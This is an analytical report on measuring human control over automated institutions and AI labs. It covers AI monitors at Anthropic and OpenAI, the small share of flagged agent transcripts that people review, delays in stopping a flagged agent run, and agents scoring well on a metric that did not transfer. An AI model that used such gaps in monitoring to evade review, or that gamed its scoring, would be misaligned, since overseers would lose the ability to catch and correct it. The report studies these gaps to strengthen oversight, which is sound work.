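PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) asked roughly 600 directors of American public companies to choose up to three AI risks that most concerned them as overseers. Thirty-five percent chose overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgment, while 69 percent chose cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property. Seventy-one percent said their board needed stronger AI skills. Directors without those skills would struggle to tell when a summary had left something out.

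AI could also strengthen a board. *2026 Corporate Governance Trends to Watch*, a briefing distributed by EIN Presswire, argues that AI can narrow the gap between what directors and management know by giving directors analysis that management didn't prepare. This works only if the directors' tool uses the underlying records, because a tool that summarizes management's paper can't supply what the paper omits.

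*AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (Associations Now, 2026) reports a Board Intelligence survey in which 86 percent of directors said rigid or inconsistent processes had led to delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the previous six months. Forty-one percent said their board spent at least half its meeting time reviewing past performance. Board Intelligence sells a remedy for these problems, so it has a reason to publicize such figures.

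### AI systems with seats on boards

A few companies have gone further and announced AI board members, though these usually have less legal power than the announcements suggest. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board, but Hong Kong law didn't recognize VITAL as a director, and the algorithm was in effect an observer. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, named a system called Aiden Insight as a board observer without a vote. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he called this "very uncommon".

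The best-documented case is Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which in October 2025 made a system called SKAI an independent board member with a vote. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that SKAI had taken part in six meetings by early January, each with three to seven items. It gave an opinion on every item and voted in favor of practically all of them, as did the other members. Where the others were unanimous, SKAI's vote couldn't have changed the result, so any influence it had came through its opinions. An assessor could test for that influence by having members record their own views before reading SKAI's.

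Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026) reports that the regulator told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person can be a director under Article 54 of the country's law on joint-stock companies. The rule is mandatory for every such company, whoever owns it. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgment and bear personal responsibility. According to Birchall, a later filing describes SKAI's membership as a pilot.

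Laws elsewhere lead to much the same result. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. British law requires at least one natural person and lets companies fill the remaining seats, but software is neither a natural person nor a company. McEnteggart also points out that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law or vouch that it is fit and proper to serve.

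These rules keep humans on the board but don't prevent them from following software. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees, or outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The statute refers to advice from persons, so it's unclear whether this protection covers advice taken directly from an AI system. If an officer presents the same analysis as a management report, the protection probably applies. A board can therefore meet its legal duties while exercising little real authority, so a lawyer's opinion that the directors acted properly isn't evidence of human control.

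The law limits how far directors can rely on others, however. British directors must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, and they must also exercise independent judgment, so they can take advice but can't let an adviser decide for them. In 2011 an Australian court held that directors of the Centro property group had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed large short-term debts as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error too. The court didn't accept the great volume of papers the directors had faced as an excuse, because a board can control the information it receives.

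If the hypothetical insurer's directors read only the software's summary before approving a rule that contradicted their own policy wording, a court that followed this reasoning would probably ask whether they could have found the contradiction by reading the rule itself.

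## Measuring how far an institution reaches per human decision-maker

Reach per human decision-maker is R = P/D, where P is an institution's outward power and D is the number of its human decision-makers. It shows how much depends on each person. Voting measures don't show this, because a director on a five-member board has the same voting power whether the board's rules govern one million claims or three million.

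At the hypothetical insurer, R rose from 2,000 claims per person in Year 1 (1,000,000/500) to 30,000 in Year 3 (3,000,000/100). Measured in payments, it rose from $4 million to $60 million per person. Both measures grew by the same factor, 15, because the average payment per claim stayed the same.

Claims tripled and the number of decision-makers fell to a fifth, so claims per decision-maker rose by a factor of 3 × 5 = 15. It's better to report each change's contribution as a factor than as an amount, because the amounts depend on which change the assessor applies first. Each person's reach grew by 28,000 claims, from 2,000 to 30,000. Growth in claims accounts for 4,000 of that increase if it is applied before the staff cuts, and 20,000 if it is applied after.

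R also equals the number of claims each person signs divided by the signed share. Each person signed 2,000 claims in Year 1 and 6,000 in Year 3, while the signed share fell from 100 to 20 percent. The factors happen to be 3 and 5 again, but here the 3 comes from faster work and the 5 from decisions that people no longer make. If the same 100 people had signed all 3,000,000 claims, R would still be 30,000, but the entire increase would come from faster work.

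### What to count as reach

| Numerator | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Comparing companies in one industry | Rises with prices, and means little for an agency or court |
| People affected | Services that touch the public directly | Counts a brief contact the same as a life-changing one |
| Assets | Banks, funds and holding companies | Includes assets that somebody else directs |
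| Decisions | Following one institution over time | Grows if the institution splits one decision into several |

Revenue is a popular numerator because companies publish it, but it can be misleading. An insurer's revenue, for example, is mostly premiums, which can rise while claimants receive less. For a regulator concerned with claimants, the number of people whose claims the insurer decides is a better numerator, even if it takes more work to find.

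### Whom to divide by

The denominator matters just as much. Suppose the insurer employed 1,000 people in Year 1 and 600 in Year 3, with one claims manager for every 20 decision-makers.

| Denominator | People, Year 1 | People, Year 3 | Claims each, Year 1 | Claims each, Year 3 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Claims managers | 25 | 5 | 40,000 | 600,000 | 15 |
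| Human decision-makers on claims | 500 | 100 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 15 |
| Directors who vote on rules | 5 | 5 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 3 |

Most outsiders can only count all staff. This understates the change here because the number of people who don't decide claims stayed close to 500.

Counting managers can exaggerate a change in reach per decision-maker, since companies can remove managers without changing who makes the decisions. Farach cites a 2023 study by Babina and colleagues in which the share of mid- and senior-level employees fell at firms that invested in AI. A company with 10,000 workers and ten subordinates per manager needs 1,111 managers in four layers. With 100 subordinates per manager, it needs 101 managers in two layers. Its reach per manager would be 11 times as high even if it made the same products for the same customers.

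The denominator should be the number of people who pass the test for a human decision-maker (authority, information, time and no penalty for disagreeing), when an assessor can identify them. If half of the hypothetical insurer's 100 people would lose pay for overruling the software, R would double to 60,000 claims per decision-maker. If nobody passed, R would be undefined, and the assessor should report that there are no human decision-makers rather than give a very large number.

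### Small organizations with great reach before current AI

High reach per person long predates current AI. Around 1930, each of the two Van Sweringen brothers controlled more than a billion dollars in railroad assets through their holding companies. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and some 450 million monthly users, or around 8 million per employee, when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014.

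OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, falls far short of WhatsApp's ratio of users to employees. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. To match WhatsApp's ratio, OpenAI would have to employ fewer than 150 people, and it employs far more.

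WhatsApp also shows how much the result depends on which measure of reach is used as the numerator. It earned only about 10 million dollars in 2013, or less than 200,000 dollars per employee, so it would have looked unremarkable by revenue. It carried people's messages but made few decisions about the people themselves. An insurer that reaches far fewer people can affect each of them much more.

These cases show that ownership structures and ordinary software can produce very high values by themselves, so there is no simple threshold above which an institution must have handed its decisions to AI.

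### Revenue per employee at Anthropic and OpenAI

Revenue per employee is the closest thing to R that outsiders can calculate for the leading AI companies. The best source is Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its stock market listing. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company filed it publicly on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results in a November 2 amendment.

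| Company and period | Revenue in dollars | Staff at end of period | Revenue per employee in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 386 million | Under 1,060 | Over 0.36 million |
| Anthropic, year to September 2025 | About 2.7 billion | About 2,000 | 1.4 million |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | About 35.3 billion | About 5,300 | 6.7 million |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 times four | About 40 billion | No recent figure | 8 million if staff is 5,000 |

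The annual revenue figure comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which also reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports $33.242 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $2.545 billion for the same months of 2025. Subtracting the nine-month figure for 2025 from the full-year figure leaves about $2.05 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Adding that to the 2026 figure gives about $35.3 billion for the year to September 2026.

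The headcount of about 5,300 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which quotes the filing. Dividing by that headcount gives $6.7 million per employee, which agrees with Anthropic's own "over $6.6 million". The previous year's $1.4 million comes from Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and dividing that year's total by it gives the staff figure of about 2,000. The 2024 staff figure is an upper limit because Anthropic says its headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

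In one year, Anthropic's revenue grew about 13-fold and its staff about 2.7-fold, so revenue per employee rose nearly fivefold. This kind of indicator can rise without job losses. Its level also depends on when the assessor counts the staff. Dividing by the average of the starting and ending headcounts, about 3,600, gives 9.7 million dollars per employee instead of 6.7 million.

OpenAI's revenue per employee is harder to estimate. Its revenue was 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Companies also release headcounts less often than revenue, so Epoch AI, which tracks revenue per employee, assumes that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. Anthropic's annualized quarterly revenue was 12.8 million dollars per employee. OpenAI would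 match that only if it had about 3,100 employees.

Even exact headcounts wouldn't make the two companies strictly comparable, because they count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a partner sold $100 worth of service and kept $20, Anthropic might record $100 and OpenAI $80.

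Annualized run rates should go in a separate column or be left out. A run rate scales recent sales, often one month's, up to a full year. Auditors must check the annual accounts in an S-1 (quarterly accounts may be unaudited), but nobody has to audit a run rate.

Run rate and annual revenue differ widely in a fast-growing company. Anthropic's run rate was 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, about twice its revenue that year. By July 2026 the run rate was over 65 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That is growth by a factor of seven from the 2025 run rate, but by a factor of 14 from 2025 revenue.

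A run rate can also stop growing while annual revenue still rises. OpenAI's run rate was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

### How much of the increase comes from automation

To isolate automation's effect on R, an assessor has to estimate what R would have been without it. Suppose claims per decision-maker at the hypothetical insurer had been growing by 10 percent a year before Year 1. Two more years of that growth would have multiplied R by 1.21, leaving a factor of 15/1.21, or about 12.4, to explain.

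Similar insurers that didn't automate are a better comparison, because they faced the same storms and economy. If their R rose by a factor of 1.5 over the period, the estimate for automation falls to 15/1.5, or 10. The 1.5 already includes the ordinary trend, so dividing by 1.21 as well would remove the trend twice. The comparison assumes the hypothetical insurer would otherwise have grown like the others. That may be wrong if it automated because it was already planning to grow faster.

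Outsourcing can account for much of what remains. Suppose 100 of the 400 decision-makers who left now do the same work at a supplier and the assessor missed them. The true count is then 200 people, R is 15,000 claims, and the estimate for automation falls from 10 to 5.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. In Epoch AI's data, the chip designer Nvidia had revenue per employee of $5.1 million based on its annual report and $4.4 million based on Forbes's figures. Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips, so their factory workers aren't in its headcount. Epoch AI also cautions that revenue per employee varies by sector and is much higher in finance than in labor-intensive industries. Comparisons are therefore more useful between companies that sell similar products and outsource similar parts of their work.

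Price changes distort any numerator measured in money. If repair costs rose by 10 percent while the hypothetical insurer still paid 2,000 dollars per claim, its 60 million dollars per decision-maker would buy only what 54.5 million bought before. When prices fall, revenue understates reach. If a company halves its prices and sells three times as much, its revenue grows by only 50 percent.

Market power can raise an institution's revenue per decision-maker without any automation. A dominant insurer, for example, can raise premiums because its customers have no alternative. An assessor should exclude this effect when estimating what automation did, but include it when estimating how much power the institution has, because market dominance is still outward power.

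Capital is the largest complication at AI companies. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. That was $2.7 billion more than its revenue. Subtracting this cost from revenue to measure what the staff contributed would give a negative number per employee, even though Anthropic's models clearly affected many people that year. Part of the spending also went to training models that would earn money later. Subtracting capital costs therefore helps explain where revenue came from, but it's a poor way to measure reach.

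According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic compares an 86-fold rise in quarterly revenue with more than fivefold growth in headcount in its filing, and attributes the difference partly to staff using Claude. Revenue per employee therefore rose by a factor of up to about 17.

But Anthropic also sells Claude, so its revenue rises when customers want more of it, whether or not its staff work any differently. The filing's comparison therefore mixes AI as a product with AI as a substitute for staff. Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. Even if the whole company had become four times as productive, a further factor of about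 four would have to come from demand, prices and computing power.

### Anthropic's forecast of 100-person companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set research directions and judge results. In that future, it says, 100-person companies could do the work of organizations with 10,000 or 100,000 people. Anthropic expects that even if AI stopped improving, a company of 100 could increasingly do the work of 1,000, with each employee in charge of many agents.

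This is a company's forecast about the effects of its own product, and the predicted gain is far larger than current evidence supports. Doing the work of 10,000 people with 100 requires a hundredfold productivity gain, while Anthropic's researchers estimated a gain of about fourfold for themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path. Anthropic also expects some uses of this reach to be harmful, such as surveillance of whole populations or manipulation tailored to each individual.

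Under the forecast, people would have very little time for each job. If each person covers the work of 100 former employees, she has just under five minutes of an eight-hour day for each job. If she covers 1,000, she has about 29 seconds. Either those jobs need very little human judgment each day, or people will leave some of the judgment to software.

### Powerful people or absent ones

R would be the same in such a company whether human control was high or low. Let c₁ and c₃ be human control at the hypothetical insurer in Years 1 and 3, each between 0 and 1, and assume that control is spread evenly over payments. The average decision-maker then steers 4c₁ million dollars in Year 1 and 60c₃ million in Year 3. Together, the decision-makers steer 2c₁ billion dollars in Year 1 and 6c₃ billion in Year 3.

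| Human control in Year 3 | Influence of the average decision-maker | Influence of all decision-makers together |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third of Year 1 | Higher | Higher |
| Between a fifteenth and a third of Year 1 | Higher | Lower |
| Less than a fifteenth of Year 1 | Lower | Lower |

R grows by a factor of 15 in all three rows. In the middle row, each remaining person has more power than before, although people as a group have lost influence. Estimating c₁ and c₃ requires other evidence, such as catch rates.

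Anthropic's figures fit more than one row. The company argues that each engineer now steers far more work than before. Under the filing, a few people also have a great deal of formal power. According to Mint, the seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four can decide how to use it. The year's revenue comes to about 5 billion dollars per founder.

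Other evidence suggests weak control. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. An employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That is one person's remark, and people who review few records could still have control through goals and rules. Revenue per employee can't show which description is more accurate.

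R is more useful for deciding where to look inside an institution. Suppose ten of the hypothetical insurer's 100 decision-makers cover 1,200,000 windshield claims (120,000 each), while the other 90 cover 1,800,000 claims of other kinds (20,000 each). The average across all 100 is still 30,000. An assessor with time to test only one team could choose the windshield team, unless the harm from a wrong decision is much greater elsewhere.

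But a low R doesn't show that a team controls the decisions it signs. If the hypothetical insurer had kept all 500 decision-makers in Year 3 and they approved whatever the software recommended, R would be only 6,000 claims. If the assessor counts job titles, an institution could also easily lower R by giving signing authority to 400 office workers who never open a claim file.

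## AI laboratories as a measured case

AI companies publish more about their own automation than most institutions do, so these measures can be applied to them as real cases, not just to an invented insurer. The evidence still has large gaps. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Anthropic has released the most detailed figures.

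### A scale for how much of the work AI does

In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed six automation levels (AL) for tasks in AI research and development (R&D).

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 and AL2 | Assists | Do the work with AI's help |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the calls and put the parts together |
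| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution | Nothing |

Anthropic applied this scale to itself in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so most of it was at AL3.

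IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company produced these figures. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, including 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude evaluators assigned the levels.

Claude therefore rated its own share of the work. Anthropic concedes that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk and that no standard method exists yet, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even modest errors would matter: if 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or AL4, but the evaluators rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19 percent instead of 26. People could check for such errors by rating a random sample of the tasks without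 seeing Claude's ratings.

A jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent can also exaggerate how much daily work changed, because many tasks may have crossed the same boundary at about the same time. For example, a team moves from AL3 to AL4 when it stops putting an agent's outputs together by hand and starts approving a finished result, even if it was already accepting nearly all of those outputs.

The 26 percent doesn't measure the share of decisions made by AI. A person still approves the output at AL4, and only AL5 work would take effect without a person deciding anything. A company could therefore do all its work at AL4 and truthfully report a signed share of 100 percent. The scale doesn't measure whether approvals at AL4 are ratification.

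An overall share can also hide where AI works without much human involvement. A company might have ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI might lead 26 of the 100 tasks. If those 26 are spread evenly, people work closely on most tasks in every line. But they could also fill two whole lines, where people would at most supervise, and part of a third. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

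### Work, review and decisions

In their November 2026 report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues separate three things a company can hand over to AI: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They judge that the leading companies have nearly finished handing over the work itself and have made the least progress with handing over decisions.

For work, they cite Anthropic's 90 percent figure and its statement that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company merged as of November. They also report that OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. By that count, agents accounted for 85 percent of all workdays (5.7/6.7).

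"Nearly finished" seems too strong, because most of Anthropic's 90 percent is AL3 work, which people still direct closely. Lines of code are also a poor measure, since Anthropic cautions that counting them measures quantity over quality.

Another problem, which Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, is that a few very large projects could greatly raise the ratio of agent labor to human labor while the same people made the same decisions. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If every agent ran throughout, that project used about 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays.

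### How many transcripts people read

At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, which comes to at least 21,000. A second automated system later examines transcripts of what agents did. It raises roughly 100,000 flags a week, of which people review only the 50 or so most serious.

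Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues infer it from the company's statement that the system flags one to two in every thousand:

- If it flags two per thousand, the total is 100,000/0.002, or 50 million transcripts a week.
- If it flags one per thousand, the total is 100,000/0.001, or 100 million.

People who read 50 of them read between one in two million and one in a million, or 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent. The comparable figure for OpenAI is higher but still tiny, as its reporting implies that monitors escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' sessions for review.

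The Anthropic estimate combines rounded figures from different reports. Pistillo and colleagues take the figure of 50 from the company's August risk report and the flagging figures from its September post, although Mint attributes all of them to the post. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the rate elsewhere in the company may differ.

The percentage is tiny partly because a transcript is a small unit. About 30,000 agents were working on that platform at any one time, which makes roughly 300 million agent-minutes a week. With 50 to 100 million transcripts, each covers only three to six minutes of work on average. A research project might produce thousands of transcripts, and the person in charge could know its results well after opening only a few.

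The estimate also covers only dedicated safety review. It excludes engineers reading the code their agents wrote or correcting them halfway through a task. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01 percent of agent activity, and readers could easily mistake this for the share covered by all human review. That share must be a good deal larger if most work is at AL3.

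### Whether reading so little means little control

A defender of the companies could reply that people don't need to read many transcripts if the monitors find the right ones, just as a bank's fraud team doesn't look at every card payment.

The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose 20 of a week's 50 million transcripts show something serious. The monitor flags 18 of them and ranks 16 among its top 50. Reviewers read those 50 and recognize 14 of the serious cases. They have then caught 70 percent of the serious cases by reading one transcript in a million. If they had picked 50 at random, they would almost certainly have found none.

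But if the same reviewers recognized only two of the 16, they would catch 10 percent while reading the same share of transcripts. The review rate therefore can't show whether people have control, though planting flaws and checking whether reviewers catch them could. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research has tested automated monitors this way at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who read what the monitors escalate. Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

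The timing of human review weakens the reply somewhat. Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a transcript within a week of its creation, which is soon enough to fix a recurring problem but too late to stop the action itself. In a case OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

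Reviewing fifty flags a week also leaves little capacity for a surge. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues allow that companies could speed up in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough in a severe one.

The reply also holds that people control agents by setting their goals. For example, Anthropic describes an experiment from April 2026 in which its researchers gave agents the open AI safety question of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment.

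By the reply's reasoning, those people were in control because the agents spent 800 hours doing exactly what they were asked to do. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a near-perfect score wasn't quite what anyone wanted. Control through goals is only as good as the scoring, and somebody has to check the results against the original purpose. That check takes far less time than reading transcripts, so the reply is partly right. It would be convincing if the companies also published how often such checks led them to reject or redo the agents' work.

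### Who still makes the decisions

According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the general direction of research and approve releases at the leading companies. Senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees have the final say on the most consequential steps.

This finding is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they infer from the rise to 26 percent that companies increasingly hand over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The inference doesn't hold, because a person approves the output at AL4, and an overall share doesn't show which decisions the AI-led tasks include. The trial in which analysts mostly chose what their agents favored is a better reason for concern, because an executive given an AI-written recommendation could do the same.

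There is some evidence that AI is getting better at the judgments people still make themselves. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgment than its researchers. But the later model did better than the earlier one, and each such improvement makes it more tempting to let the model choose.

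Pistillo and colleagues suggest one way to notice if that happens: record how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking anyone. Like a manager with a spending limit, an agent that can start only small experiments has to bring its larger ideas to a person, whatever its automation level.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All the figures so far come from the companies. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

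METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. If the pace doubled and that share is right, the pace would have risen by about 20 percent without AI.

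Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work needn't speed up the company as much. The sixfold difference between the polls and the measured pace is a good reason to distrust any assessment of automation that rests on asking employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members when it concluded in February 2026 that its latest model posed little risk of automating R&D.

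METR measured speed rather than human control. Its evidence on control is mostly staff reports that research advances chiefly through people using AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that none of its work is at AL5. But a doubled pace affects control indirectly, because people have half as long to consider each step of the same size.

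Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through the assessment. METR therefore didn't verify Anthropic's own estimate, which was about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI R&D in one week of July.

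Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, and METR's own worries about speed make it more serious. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment.

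METR's access was still useful, because it led to a different conclusion from the one Anthropic had published. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it found that the public report understated how fast development was accelerating.

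### What the companies don't yet count

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, several months before most of these figures appeared. Chan and colleagues frame control in terms of an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If agents produce twice as much code and reviewers check the same amount as before, the gap grows. No single metric captures this gap, so they recommend reading several together. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be especially worrying if errors in AI's work were also rising.

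| Question | A metric that Chan and colleagues propose | Closest available figure |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work does AI do? | How researchers spend their time | Claude leads 26 percent at Anthropic; 5.7 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI |
| Is progress speeding up? | Tests of AI's research ability | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, according to METR |
| Does oversight catch errors? | Retrospective studies of errors that got through | The number of transcripts people read, but no catch rate for those people |
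| Does AI take part in high-stakes decisions? | AI use in such decisions | No count, only reports that people still make them |

OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models, and proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and differences in data and text encoding make companies' figures hard to compare, as Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The larger limitation for assessing human control is that perplexity describes the model and not the company, so it would be the same whether people or agents had made every decision in developing the model.

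The published figures thus give more detail about work and speed than about decisions. Chan and colleagues list AI use in high-stakes decisions among the easiest metrics for a company to start tracking, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. They also suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence. Companies have less reason for secrecy here than they did with METR's evidence, because a competitor would learn very little about building better models from figures on who approved each release and what they read first.

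## Public agencies and companies that handed decisions to machines

People at the leading AI companies still approve the results of automated work. Agencies in Michigan and Australia removed human approval years earlier, when they let software decide that people owed them money. Courts, auditors and a royal commission later reconstructed what happened.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it handled suspected fraud:

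1. The software compared claimants' records with the wages their employers reported, and flagged mismatches.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. It recorded fraud if she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It also recorded fraud if she chose certain answers, even if she indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.
4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
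5. If she neither appealed nor paid, it intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish her wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS ran on "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules, and the agency had written these itself.

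CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had suggested that the agency's software only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Even that design discouraged disagreement, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. CSG also advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered such findings too punitive. That reluctance could spare a claimant a false accusation, but full automation took the decision away from staff.

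One of those accused was Grant Bauserman. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money.

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed.

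| How the agency first handled the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

That comes to about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70 percent of the total. Some people had more than one case, so the number of people wrongly accused was probably closer to 32,000. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that an earlier review covered only some of the cases and found that 93 percent of those were wrong. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't intended fraud. The software was therefore less reliable at finding fraud than overpayments.

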